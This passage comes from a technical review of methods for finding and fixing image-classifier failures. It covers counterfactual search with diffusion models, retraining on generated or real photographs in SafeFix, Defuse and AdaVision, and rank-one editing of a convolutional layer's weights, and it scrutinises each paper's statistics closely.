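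The same group's Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, deal with a conflict between the two models. The generator moves the picture in a direction v, towards something natural, while the classifier pushes it in a direction u, towards the target class, and the two may oppose each other. CLEAR splits u into a part u_∥ along the line of v and a part u_⊥ at right angles to it. When u opposes v, it uses

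û = u_⊥ + (1 − β) u_∥.

The number β is 0 when u and v are at right angles and reaches 1 when the angle between them is 120° or more. When β is 1, the classifier can still push the picture sideways but no longer directly against the generator. CLEAR runs 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME, a diffusion method from 2022. It flipped the prediction on 99.6% of faces in a test on smiling and 100% in a test on age.

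*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on faithfulness, meaning that an edit should reflect how the classifier decides. Its method, Mirror-CFE, works with the classifier's features, the numbers that its head multiplies by W. The boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal. Mirror-CFE moves the features straight across this boundary to their mirror image on the other side, which swaps the probabilities of the two classes. A generator learns to draw a picture for each point on the way, so one can watch a 9 gradually turn into a 4.

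### When the new prediction is correct

If the search turns a 9 into a 4, the classifier is right to call it a 4, so this isn't a failure. The same problem arises with the blond person. The search got the answer "not blond" both by adding a beard and by darkening the hair. The classifier is wrong in the first case, because the person is still blond, but right in the second. Both edits raise the target score, so we can't distinguish them by that score alone.

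Much of the research on diffusion models aims to find edits like the darker hair. Augustin and colleagues designed DVCE to produce realistic members of the target class, because these show which features the classifier associates with that class. When CLEAR adds a smile and the prediction changes to "smiling", the classifier is correct. The 99.6% therefore measures success at explaining the classifier, not how often the classifier is wrong. A search for failures has to change the prediction without changing the true class, and researchers have tried several ways to keep the true class fixed.

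Distance terms keep the edit small, but a small edit can still change what the image shows. Closing a mouth alters few pixels but may remove a smile. Replacing the whole background alters most pixels, but a photo of a fly still shows a fly. A strong distance term can also bring back adversarial perturbations. Chowdhury and colleagues found that when they penalised distance from the original, their generator learned to flip the prediction with invisible noise.

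They test for this by blurring the edited picture, which should destroy such noise, and classifying it again. On handwritten digits, an older method called ExpGAN flipped every prediction, but only 61% of its flips survived the blur, compared with 99% for Mirror-CFE. But the test misses a lot of this noise. On pictures of blood cells, 99% of the flips from PGD, a standard adversarial attack, survived the blur. So did 99% of Mirror-CFE's first flips on pictures of clothing, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of the examples they show as adversarial.

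Masks limit where the image can change. FiRe and CLEAR find the pixels that most affect the target score and protect the rest. This keeps the edit local, but the editable pixels are often the ones that define the class, such as the mouth in a test on smiling. DiG-IN's mask also protects the background and lets the object change. To find failures, one would usually want to protect the pixels that define the class and change the others.

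Augustin and colleagues tried this in another DiG-IN experiment, keeping the object fixed and changing the background to raise or lower the activity of a single feature in the network. The score for "fiddler crab" changed dramatically as sand appeared or disappeared around the crab. In a related test, they altered the surface of the water around a fireboat until the classifier labeled the image "great white shark", even though the fireboat was still in plain view and there was no sign of a shark. These are clear mistakes, but a mask of this kind can't reveal faults that depend on the object's own appearance, such as the thin sixes in Defuse. It could also let the generator add a bee to the flower beside the fly, which would make "bee" a reasonable label.

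The last safeguard is a second classifier. DVCE needs one because the gradients of an ordinary classifier barely changed the picture visibly. Augustin and colleagues add a robust classifier, one trained to resist adversarial perturbations, whose gradients correspond better to visible features. If its gradient is more than 30° away from that of the classifier under test, the program rotates it until the angle is exactly 30°. The resulting step is

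0.87 × (gradient of the classifier under test) + 0.5 × (sideways part from the robust classifier),

with both parts scaled to length one. The step still raises the score of the classifier under test, at least if it is small enough. But that classifier's own part is the one that looks like noise, so most of what a person sees in the edit presumably comes from the robust classifier.

Two later studies support this. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle during edits of 100 pictures and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the program almost always used the mixture. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied the procedure to a random classifier that had learned nothing and still obtained meaningful edits. A before-and-after pair made this way may therefore show what the robust classifier relies on. The procedure also doesn't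 keep the true class fixed, and if anything it encourages visible features of the target class.

ZOOM uses CLIP as a second classifier to check that the true class hasn't changed. In a study by Luo and colleagues, 34 people agreed that the class was the same in 91% to 94% of cases for faces and 88% to 90% for animals. The check mostly works, but in around one flip in ten the true class may have changed, making the new prediction correct. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the check also assumes CLIP is unbiased. If CLIP and the classifier being tested both associate bangs with youth, the third term in the loss will penalize changes to the bangs, and the search could miss this fault.

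Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, train a second network from scratch to imitate the classifier under test, and count a flip only if both networks' predictions change. Noise tailored to one network's weights should have less effect on the other. In a test on blond hair, DiME achieved such flips on only 20% of pictures and another diffusion method, ACE, on 26.5%. SCE, the method from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design*, reached 92%. These figures are a useful correction to the flip rates near 100% on smiles, though the tasks differ. The second network has probably learned the original's faults too, so a beard that misleads one may well mislead both. Agreement between them is evidence of a visible change, but it doesn't show whether the hair is still blond.

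Bender and Morik leave that decision to a "teacher", which can be a person. The teacher sorts the edits into those that changed the hair colour and those that changed only something else. The second group contains the failures, which Bender and Morik add to the training data under the original label. Their generator changes one direction at a time in a model's features, so the teacher can save work by judging a whole direction at once.

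### What the search needs from the classifier

Prompt sampling needs only the classifier's outputs. ZOOM, DVCE, DiG-IN, FiRe and CLEAR need its gradients, which in practice means having its weights. Someone who can only send images to a company's classifier over the internet can't run them. Defuse doesn't need gradients because it only checks the predicted label. Some diffusion methods also avoid gradients, but according to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* they do worse on the usual measures.

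Bender and Morik get around the need for gradients by copying the classifier. They collect its outputs on many pictures and fit a simple formula, w·z, that predicts them from the numbers z that a general-purpose model such as CLIP gives each picture. To reverse the answer along a chosen direction v, they add

−2 (w·z) / (w·v) × v

to z, which turns the score w·z into −w·z, and a diffusion model draws the result. This produced about 12 faces a second, compared with 0.02 or fewer for DiME, ACE and SCE. The weakness is that an edit that flips the copy may not flip the original. In the test on blond hair, 42% of the edits counted as flips, which is better than DiME or ACE but less than half of what SCE achieved.

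Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, use no generator. Their classifier uses a photograph's embedding, the numbers a vision-language model produces to represent it, to decide whether the photograph is private. They subtract the embedding of a concept such as "license" from the photograph's embedding and check whether the classifier's answer changes. This avoids the computation and visual faults that come with generating pictures, but it leaves no edited picture to inspect.

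None of these searches measures how often a failure occurs. One flipped pair can't establish that beards are a failure mode. That requires testing the classifier on a new set of pictures, as the captions in the broad search did. Augustin and colleagues partly did this for the stone bridges that DiG-IN had found. They checked ImageNet's photographs of viaducts and found that CLIP classified 14% of them as steel arch bridges.

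## The case for repair with data: training on generated failures

A search for failures produces pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and the correct label usually comes from the prompt or the starting photograph. The simplest repair is to train the classifier on these pictures. This does not require knowing which weights cause the fault, because gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss. One training run can also address several faults, since pictures of flies on flowers, crayfish in nets and robins in flight can all go into the same training set.

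The original photographs can also stay in the training set. If a change to the weights helps with flies on flowers but makes the network worse at recognising bees, the loss on the original photographs of bees goes up, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring it back down. Fine-tuning on the failures alone, or on a single example as some editing methods do, lacks this check.

### Training on old and new pictures together

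For the repair step of Defuse, Slack and colleagues write this balance into the loss:

loss = L(old data) + λ L(failures),

where L is the cross-entropy and λ sets how much the failures count. A large λ fixes the failures faster but puts ordinary accuracy at risk. Slack and colleagues drew 256 pictures from each failure region for training and another 256 for testing. They tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on ordinary pictures.

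| Classifier | Failure regions, before | Failure regions, after | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 29.1% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| House numbers | 31.2% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 27.8% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

The repair worked very well inside the regions, but the test pictures there came from the same generator and the same groups as the training pictures, so the scores don't show how the repaired classifier handles thin sixes that a person wrote. Grouping the failures seems to have mattered, because accuracy in the regions reached only 58.3% for digits and 65.4% for house numbers when Slack and colleagues fine-tuned on ungrouped failures. Accuracy on ordinary digits still rose to 99.1%, so that improvement probably came from the extra training and not from the regions.

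Slack and colleagues describe the effects on the ordinary test sets as minor. For traffic signs, accuracy fell by one point, which raised the number of errors on the 6,315 test pictures from about 82 to about 145. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often signs like those in the failure regions appear on the road, which Defuse doesn't measure.

Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, use the same kind of weighted loss but retrain only the classifier's head, which takes much less compute. They ask ChatGPT for backgrounds in which a class rarely appears, such as a jungle canopy for a Siberian husky. They use CLIP to match each photograph the classifier got wrong with one of these backgrounds, then use Stable Diffusion to generate images of the class in front of the backgrounds matched most often. They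 use half of the classifier's errors to choose the backgrounds and the other half for testing.

After the repair, a ResNet-50 was right on 27% of the held-out errors, compared with 11% when the prompts gave only the class name and no background. Networks of the same family tend to fail on the same photographs, and a single set of pictures made for all the ResNets fixed 22% of the ResNet-50's held-out errors.

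A test set made only of the network's errors can't be used to detect new mistakes, because accuracy on it starts at zero. On 20,000 other ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.31% to 76.71%, a gain of 80 photographs. The network had misclassified about 4,740 of the 20,000 before the repair. If the repair fixed 27% of these errors too, it corrected about 1,290 photographs and must have introduced about 1,210 new errors. The repair therefore seems to have caused nearly as many errors as it fixed, even though the loss included the old data.

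### SafeFix: editing real photographs

Pictures generated from a prompt alone can differ from the training photographs in many ways besides the intended one. For example, a prompt for a sad person with red hair doesn't specify the pose, the lighting or the shape of the face. With SafeFix, Xu and colleagues try to avoid unintended differences by starting from real training photographs and changing only the attributes that cause the classifier to fail.

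SafeFix starts by diagnosing the classifier's failures. It tags the photographs with attributes, much as HiBug does, then flags any rare attribute value on which accuracy is at least one point below the average. For a ResNet-18 that detects lipstick in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Xu and colleagues selected red hair, brown skin and a sad expression.

SafeFix then takes a training photograph without these attributes and extracts a soft outline of it. ControlNet, an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion follow a given outline, redraws the picture from a prompt that includes, for example, "vibrant red hair". A black-haired woman with lipstick becomes a red-haired woman with lipstick, and the label stays the same. SafeFix does the same with photographs of people without lipstick, so the new pictures shouldn't teach the network to associate red hair with lipstick.

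The generator doesn't always make the requested change. In one attempt, it turned the background reddish and left the hair unchanged. SafeFix therefore passes each picture to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the person has brown skin or is wearing lipstick. A picture has to pass every question, and about 70% of the faces do. Generating 1,000 faces takes slightly over an hour on one A100 chip, and filtering them takes another ten minutes. Xu and colleagues then retrain the network on the original photographs and the new pictures together.

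The tests used 80,000 training and 20,000 validation photographs for lipstick, and 10,400 training and 2,600 validation photographs for ten ImageNet classes of everyday objects, such as backpacks and coffee mugs. The table shows validation accuracy after adding 1,000 pictures for lipstick or 100 for the objects. The middle column uses prompts in the style of HiBug, which name the failing attributes but don't start from a photograph.

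| Task and network | Original | HiBug prompts | SafeFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, ResNet-18 | 90.68% | 90.93% | 91.69% |
| Lipstick, vision transformer | 85.07% | 87.60% | 87.65% |
| Lipstick, CLIP | 89.85% | 90.03% | 90.72% |
| Objects, ResNet-18 | 71.81% | 73.27% | 74.08% |
| Objects, vision transformer | 97.46% | 97.45% | 98.01% |
| Objects, CLIP | 93.73% | 93.35% | 94.25% |

SafeFix comes first in every row, though by only 0.05 points in the second. Adding 10,000 new faces instead of 1,000 made little difference, with the ResNet-18 reaching 91.71%.

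The number of flagged slices also fell. For lipstick, it fell from 10 to 4 when Xu and colleagues added images for all three attributes, and from 10 to 7 when they added only sad faces. For the objects, it fell from 13 to 7 when they added both pink items and items made of fabric, to 9 with pink alone, and to 10 with fabric alone. This supports the argument that one run can repair several faults at once.

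Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. With 1,000 new faces, plain prompts gave 90.93% accuracy. Adding only the filter raised this to 91.15%, adding only ControlNet to 91.35%, and adding both to 91.69%. ControlNet, which starts from real photographs, evidently contributed more than filtering. With 5,000 faces, the filter alone gave slightly lower accuracy than plain prompts (90.73% against 90.87%), but a difference that small could be chance.

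### How much of the gain is repair

Xu and colleagues flagged slices that scored badly on the validation photographs, then tested the repaired network on the same photographs. A slice can score badly because of a real weakness or because of bad luck. Training starts from random weights, so a borderline photograph can be classified correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. A slice that did unusually badly in one run will therefore tend to do better in another, even without any repair, an effect called regression to the mean. Retraining the network without new pictures would show which slices recover anyway, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a run.

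Chen and colleagues provide some evidence in HiBug of how much of a low score can be luck. They picked slices that scored at least 20 points below the network's overall accuracy, then tested the same network on new photographs with the same attributes. The gap shrank to about ten points for lipstick (80.4% on the slices and 90.7% overall) and for ten ImageNet classes, but it was still 24 points for retail products. In two of the three tasks, at least half of the gap disappeared without any repair. The effect could be weaker in SafeFix, because HiBug changed the photographs rather than the network, and many of its slices are small because they combine several attributes. Chen and colleagues point out in HiBug2 that results on larger slices are more likely to hold for new data.

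The number of flagged slices fell from ten to four after the repair. Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation for this if Xu and colleagues searched all the slices again, because new slices flagged by chance would have replaced the old ones. They don't say whether they did, but they warn that the count depends on the thresholds.

The most impressive result was on objects made of fabric, where the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 65.85% to 75.61%. The smallest test set that gives these percentages has 41 photographs, with 27 classified correctly before the repair and 31 after. If the test set was that small, the true accuracy could plausibly have been from 50% to 78% before the repair and from 61% to 86% after it.

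Both tests used the same photographs, so counting how many changed is more informative. In the best case, four went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. If each change were a coin toss, all four would go the right way one time in 16. If seven photographs improved and three got worse, which is also a net gain of four, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in six. The fabric result is therefore compatible with either a successful repair or no repair at all.

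Accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, which is consistent with an increase from 72 to 77 correct out of 103. Pink and fabric together would then account for at most nine newly correct photographs. But the network's overall gain of 2.27 points is 59 photographs out of 2,600, so about 50 of them showed objects that were neither pink nor fabric. Xu and colleagues argue that the gains are concentrated on the targeted slices, citing unchanged accuracy on objects in front of rocks. The totals suggest a more general improvement, or a lucky training run. A method that edits photographs without targeting any failure achieved more than half of the gain, raising the same network's accuracy to 73.05%.

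The results on red hair come from a larger sample and look similar. After Xu and colleagues added 10,000 pictures, the number of red-haired people classified correctly rose from 559 to 567 out of 621, a gain of 1.3 points, while accuracy over all faces rose by about one point. The original accuracy on red hair is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues give it as 89.01% in one place, which is low enough for SafeFix to flag red hair as a fault. But 559 out of 621 is 90.02%, only 0.66 points below average, so red hair wouldn't count as a fault under the one-point rule.

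Another experiment tests whether the diagnosis matters. CLIP did badly on people with yellow hair but not on people with red hair, although both were rare. Adding pictures with yellow hair raised its accuracy on that slice by 5.14 points, whereas adding pictures with red hair lowered its accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a warning against adding pictures indiscriminately. If the slice is the same 621 people, the drop amounts to five people, and two training runs could easily differ by that much. The gain on yellow hair is better evidence for the value of diagnosis. Even the unneeded pictures with red hair brought some comparable gains on other attributes, such as sad faces.

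SafeFix probably does improve these classifiers a little, since it beat the alternatives on both tasks and all three networks. There is much weaker evidence that it repairs the specific faults it diagnoses. Testing on new photographs of the flagged slices and training several times with each method would settle most of these doubts.

### Training on counterexamples

Generated pictures can help much more when a network relies on a misleading cue. Researchers call such a network a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of the people around it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) repair these networks using the before-and-after pairs that guided search produces.

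Suppose nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women, and the network has learned to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. When the search changes a photograph of a blond woman until the prediction flips to "not blond", the result is sometimes a blond man. In Bender and Morik's method, a teacher picks out such pictures, and they go into the training set under their original label, "blond". The network then trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle can repeat. Nobody has to identify the misleading cue in advance, because the search produces pictures that expose it.

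Bender and colleagues measured accuracy separately on four groups (each class with and without the cue) and averaged the results, so a network can't score well by doing well only on the common groups. For the first four tasks in the table, they used 1,000 training pictures in which the cue and the class were strongly linked.

| Task | Misleading cue | Before | After | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
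| Brightness of a square | background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Tumour in a tissue slide | hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Growth stage of a rat's egg follicle | size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The follicles are the most realistic case. Biologists tell the two stages apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Only 117 of the 1,507 pictures show a small growing follicle. The alternatives in the last column had an advantage, because Bender and colleagues gave them information on which pictures contained the cue. Augmenting the data with a diffusion model without targeting the network's weaknesses didn't improve accuracy on tumours or follicles.

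These gains are much larger than those of SafeFix, partly because the original networks were barely better than guessing on the squares, the smiles and the tumours. Counterexample training also works when the cue and the class always go together, as when the training set contains no blond men. Methods that give more weight to the rare group can't help in that case, because the group has no examples to weight.

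Most of the results, though, depend on an unusually good teacher, a network that Bender and colleagues had trained on additional data without the misleading link. Anyone who has such data could train the classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher, who helped too, but only on the squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network to guessing, so wrong labels can do more harm than the original fault.

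The result also depends on the search method. Accuracy on tumours fell from 55.3% to 48.4% with DiME and didn't change with ACE. Only SCE, the method used for the figures in the table, improved the network on all three tasks where Bender and colleagues compared the methods.

### Whether real photographs would do better

Generated pictures have faults such as missing objects and wrong details, so real photographs of the same failure mode, if they exist, may be better to train on. Chen and colleagues tried both kinds with HiBug, using ten ImageNet classes and a separate test set of 2,000 photographs. They wrote prompts for the generated pictures by filling in a template with attributes from the slices with the most errors, such as several black dogs with a person in the snow. They chose the real photographs from a pool of 10,000, selecting ones with the failing attributes and preferring those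 on which the network was least confident.

| Pictures added to the training set | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7% |
| 1,000 generated from the class name | 10.9% |
| 1,000 generated from failing attributes | 10.7% |
| 1,000 real, picked at random | 10.8% |
| 1,000 real, chosen by failing attributes | 9.8% |
| 10,000 generated from the class name | 8.8% |
| 10,000 generated from failing attributes | 8.0% |

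At 1,000 pictures, the chosen photographs gave the lowest error, while generated pictures did about as well as random photographs. Naming the failing attributes in the prompt made a difference of only 0.2 points, or four test photographs. With 10,000 pictures, it made a difference of 0.8 points, which is still small compared with the 3.9 points from adding pictures of any kind. But generated pictures are easier to get, and 10,000 of them gave a lower error than the 1,000 chosen photographs. That comparison may be more relevant for a user who has few photographs but can generate as many pictures as needed.

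*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes a repair that uses only real photographs. A person using its system, AdaVision, types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. The person marks some as passes or failures. AdaVision then combines the CLIP embeddings of the failures and the topic and searches again, so each round finds pictures more like the ones that failed. A language model suggests further topics. In a study with 40 participants, people found almost twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a plain search.

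To repair ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 600 photographs, 20 for each of 30 failing topics. The topics came from six ImageNet classes and included bananas on kitchen counters and witches riding brooms. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on 600 photographs of the same six classes, retrieved without the failing topics.

| Test photographs | Before | After 600 general photographs | After 600 failing photographs |
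|---|---|---|---|
| Failing topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Failing topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Related topics that might suffer | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

This is a stronger test than most of those for generated pictures. Each topic had 50 new photographs from LAION-5B, and the results held on photographs from another source. The control shows that 9.9 points of the 18.6-point gain came from having more web photographs of the six classes, while the failing topics accounted for the other 8.7.

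Gao and colleagues also checked for damage where it was most likely. The network had often labelled lemons next to tea as "consomme", so they tested whether it could still recognise consommé after training on the lemon images. It could, and accuracy on 19 such topics rose slightly. The damage that Xu and colleagues expect from simple fine-tuning therefore didn't appear in this experiment. But Gao and colleagues caution that smaller networks may forget more and may need some of the original data added to their training. They also tried only one round of repair on six classes.

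AdaVision was not compared with a generator, but Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared retrieved photographs with generated pictures in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They point out that Stable Diffusion was trained on a collection of photographs, LAION-2B, so its pictures can't contain more information about the world than those photographs do. They fine-tuned CLIP either on pictures from Stable Diffusion or on the same number of photographs retrieved from LAION-2B, and tested it on five tasks.

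The gap between training on photographs and training on generated pictures was largest for recognising aircraft models. CLIP's accuracy on this task rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated pictures, and to 82.7% with 139,000 photographs. Geng and colleagues needed 500,000 generated pictures to match the accuracy they got from 15,000 photographs. Adding generated pictures to the full set of aircraft photographs gave lower accuracy than using the photographs alone. Across all five tasks, photographs did at least as well as generated pictures, which lowered accuracy in some tests.

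Geng and colleagues identified two causes. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number of engines or wheels, a serious problem when such details define the class. The generator also leaves small blurs and other traces. To separate the two causes, they added noise to real photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which leaves the generator's traces but keeps most of the content. For aircraft, both causes mattered. Even a little of this treatment made the photographs less useful for training, but at medium strength, which left the engines correct, they were still much better training data than fully generated pictures. For ordinary ImageNet classes, the traces did little harm until the noise was fairly strong.

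This supports SafeFix's approach of editing photographs instead of starting from a prompt. But Geng and colleagues trained on whole classes, not failure modes, so they didn't test repair directly. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is also old. They chose it because its training photographs were public, which the comparison required. They mention an earlier study with a different result, in which a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to medical images produced better training data than medical images from LAION.

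More recent results are mixed. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) is about detecting bubbles in camera images from laboratories where robots run the experiments. With the training set fixed at 2,240 pictures, accuracy hardly changed when up to a quarter of them were synthetic, and it was still at least 99.17% when three quarters were. Accuracy dropped markedly with synthetic pictures alone, so they didn't fully replace photographs, but at about two cents each they are a cheap way to get more examples of the rare bubbles.

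*SynGallery* (2026) reports the opposite result for recognising individual paintings. With 12,403 training pictures, synthetic views of the paintings in a gallery gave a precision score of 73.47, compared with 67.18 for studio photographs. The full set of 24,490 synthetic views also beat a set of 397,000 photographs, except when the test included other objects, such as busts, which the synthetic set lacked. The synthetic views were made from catalogue photographs, so they showed real paintings from new viewpoints. That may be why they avoided the problem with the aircraft, where the generator had to draw the defining details.

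None of these comparisons tests the repair of a diagnosed failure mode with equal numbers of retrieved and generated pictures. HiBug comes closest, and there photographs worked better than the same number of generated pictures. Geng and colleagues suggest that generators may be most useful for combinations that are rare or absent in the photographs they learned from, and failure modes are often such combinations. Gao and colleagues needed 20 training photographs per topic and another 50 to test the result, whereas Metzen and colleagues had only 16 real photographs of orange minivans in the snow.

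## The case for direct editing: rewriting one rule in a convolutional network

A classifier is harder to repair with data when the pictures it fails on are rarer. *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that associates cows with grass because most photographs of cows show pastures. To correct this with data, somebody has to photograph cows in many other places. Even then, the photographs specify the intended behaviour only indirectly, and gradient descent may fit them in some other way. Engineers who fine-tune a network on cars with wooden wheels can't know in advance whether it will also recognise scooters with wooden wheels.

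Santurkar and colleagues instead change the rule directly. The user picks a concept, such as snow-covered road, and a replacement, such as ordinary road. A program then adjusts the weights of one layer so that the network processes the concept like its replacement. The edit doesn't depend on the vehicle's class, so one made with a picture of a police van should also help with fire engines and school buses.

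### A layer as a memory

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method as a way to edit image generators. One of its edits made a generator of church pictures draw trees where it used to draw domes.

A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, and each layer applies the same weights at every position. The input at one position is a list of numbers that describes a small part of the picture. Bau and colleagues call this list a key, k. The layer multiplies the key by its weights W to produce a value, v = Wk, and passes it to the next layer. One can therefore think of the layer as a memory that holds a value for each key. Similar parts of different pictures have similar keys, so changing the value for one patch of snow should also change it for snow in other pictures. This works less well in vision transformers, whose attention layers mix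 information from the whole picture into every position.

Changing the value for one key usually changes the values for others, because the keys are not all at right angles to one another. The key for a snow-covered road, for example, overlaps with those for bare roads and white walls. The method looks for the edit that changes the other values least.

### The smallest change that stores a new value

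Let k* be the key for snow-covered road and v* the value that the network now produces for ordinary road. If we change the weights by Δ, the value for each old key kᵢ moves by Δkᵢ. We want the Δ that makes

Σ |Δkᵢ|² as small as possible, while (W + Δ)k* = v*.

The sum depends on the old keys only through the table C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of features occurs together in ordinary pictures. Bau and colleagues call C the covariance when the keys average zero. Minimising the sum under the constraint gives a change of the form Δ = Λuᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k* and Λ is a list with one unknown number for each output. Putting this into the constraint gives Λ(u·k*) = v* − Wk*, so the new weights are

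W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (u·k*).

Every row of the change is a multiple of the same list u. A table with this property has rank one, hence the name rank-one editing.

The formula also gives the effect on any other key k, whose value moves by

(v* − Wk*) × (u·k) / (u·k*).

The fraction is 1 for the key that the user edited and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with u. It determines both how far the edit generalises and what side effects it has. If the snow under a school bus has a fraction of 0.9, it gets 90% of the correction, but a white wall with a fraction of 0.3 also gets 30% of the correction, which it didn't need.

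A toy example with two features shows what C does. Suppose that the first number in a key measures flat ground and the second measures whiteness. An ordinary road is (1, 0) and a snow-covered road is (1, 1). The layer starts by passing every key on unchanged, so W is the identity, and the user wants the snowy road to produce the value of an ordinary one:

- k* = (1, 1) and v* = (1, 0), so the missing correction v* − Wk* is (0, −1).
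- Four of the old keys are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- This gives u = (0.25, 1) and u·k* = 1.25.
- The first row of W′ stays at (1, 0). The second becomes (0, 1) − (0.25, 1)/1.25 = (−0.2, 0.2).

The new weights map (1, 1) to (1, 0), as intended. They also change the value for an ordinary road from (1, 0) to (1, −0.2), a shift of 0.2. If C were the identity, which would treat both features as equally common, the second row of the new weights would be (−0.5, 0.5) and the shift would be 0.5.

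The edit shifts the common key less by shifting the rare one more. A white object, (0, 1), shifts by 0.8 instead of 0.5. The total squared shift over the five old keys falls from 1.25 to 0.80, so the edit is better on average but worse for white objects. In a real network, the harm from an edit may fall mainly on rare kinds of picture, where it barely changes average accuracy.

Real layers also rescale their outputs and set negative ones to zero, so the formula for Λ no longer holds exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction u and find Λ by gradient descent. Their tests on generators suggest that fixing the direction matters. When they replaced domes with trees, the rank-one edit changed 49% of the dome pixels correctly, compared with 41% when gradient descent could change the layer's weights in any direction and 10% when it could change all the generator's weights. On a measure of unwanted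 changes outside the domes, the rank-one edit scored 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the unrestricted edit to the layer and 0.31 for the edit to the whole generator.

### One pair of pictures

To edit a classifier, Santurkar and colleagues start with a pair of images that they call an exemplar. The first, x, is an ordinary photograph, such as one of a police van on a road. The second, x′, is the same photograph with snow in place of the road. A mask marks the pixels that changed.

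The program runs both pictures through the network. It takes the keys from the snowy version just before the chosen layer, and the values from the original just after that layer. It then edits the layer so that the snowy keys produce the original values. The mask covers many positions, each with its own key, so the program uses the main direction these keys share as its k*.

This procedure doesn't use the label "police van". The target is the network's own response to a picture it already classifies correctly, so the edit reuses the network's existing representation of roads and doesn't have to add anything about vans.

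### Snow and iPods

The first test used VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which often fails on vehicles in snow. Santurkar and colleagues took a photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and covered it with a snow texture from the photo site Flickr. They edited the network's last convolutional layer using only the original photograph and the altered version. They tested the edited network on real Flickr photographs from seven other classes, including racing cars, fire engines, school buses and traffic lights.

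Accuracy went up across several classes. The prediction for one photograph changed from "snowmobile" to "motor scooter" and for another from "snowplow" to "traffic light", and both new predictions were correct. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar didn't help, whether it changed only that layer or all the layers from there to the output. The test was small, with about 20 photographs for most classes and nine for traffic lights, so one photograph can change a class's accuracy by five percentage points or more.

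The edit could have damaged classes in which snow is a useful clue, such as "ski". Santurkar and colleagues found 246 ImageNet test photographs that contain snow, and accuracy on them fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or from 227 correct to 224. That is a small loss, although the edit may have broken more than three predictions and corrected others. The researchers also warn against this edit if the task includes classes that a network can't recognise without snow.

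The same problem would arise with the fly on a flower. A user could edit the network to process flowers like leaves, which might stop it from calling the fly a bee. But "daisy" is also an ImageNet class, and the edit would probably make daisies harder to recognise. It would be safer here to add photographs of flies on flowers to the training set and keep the daisies in it.

The second test dealt with a known weakness of CLIP. When a household object has a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it, CLIP tends to classify the object as an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six objects with such a label, among them a teapot, a mug and a wine bottle, and edited CLIP to process the word like a blank area. They tried two exemplars, a photograph of the teapot with the handwritten label and an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word typed on it. Editing with either one corrected all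 the errors.

Fine-tuning on one exemplar did worse. Fine-tuning a single layer left CLIP still classifying three of the six objects as iPods. Fine-tuning the later layers too removed most of the errors, but CLIP then labelled the vase "teapot", the exemplar's class, and became less accurate on pictures of real iPods. Six photographs of one trick can't establish how reliable editing is, but the can opener is good evidence that the edit can carry over from a typed word on one object to handwriting on others.

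### The large test

Santurkar and colleagues then built a much larger test automatically. A segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to an object or material, located concepts such as "wheel", "grass" or "sea" in existing photographs. A style-transfer program, which repaints an area in the texture of another picture, made the wheels look like wood or the grass look like snow. The test used VGG and ResNet models trained on ImageNet or Places-365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes.

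For each combination of concept and style, they took a few exemplars, such as three or ten, from one randomly chosen class. They tested the edit on other repainted pictures from the same class and from other classes, some of them with a different piece of wood or a different patch of snow. They only counted pictures that the network had classified correctly before the repainting, and measured

errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit.

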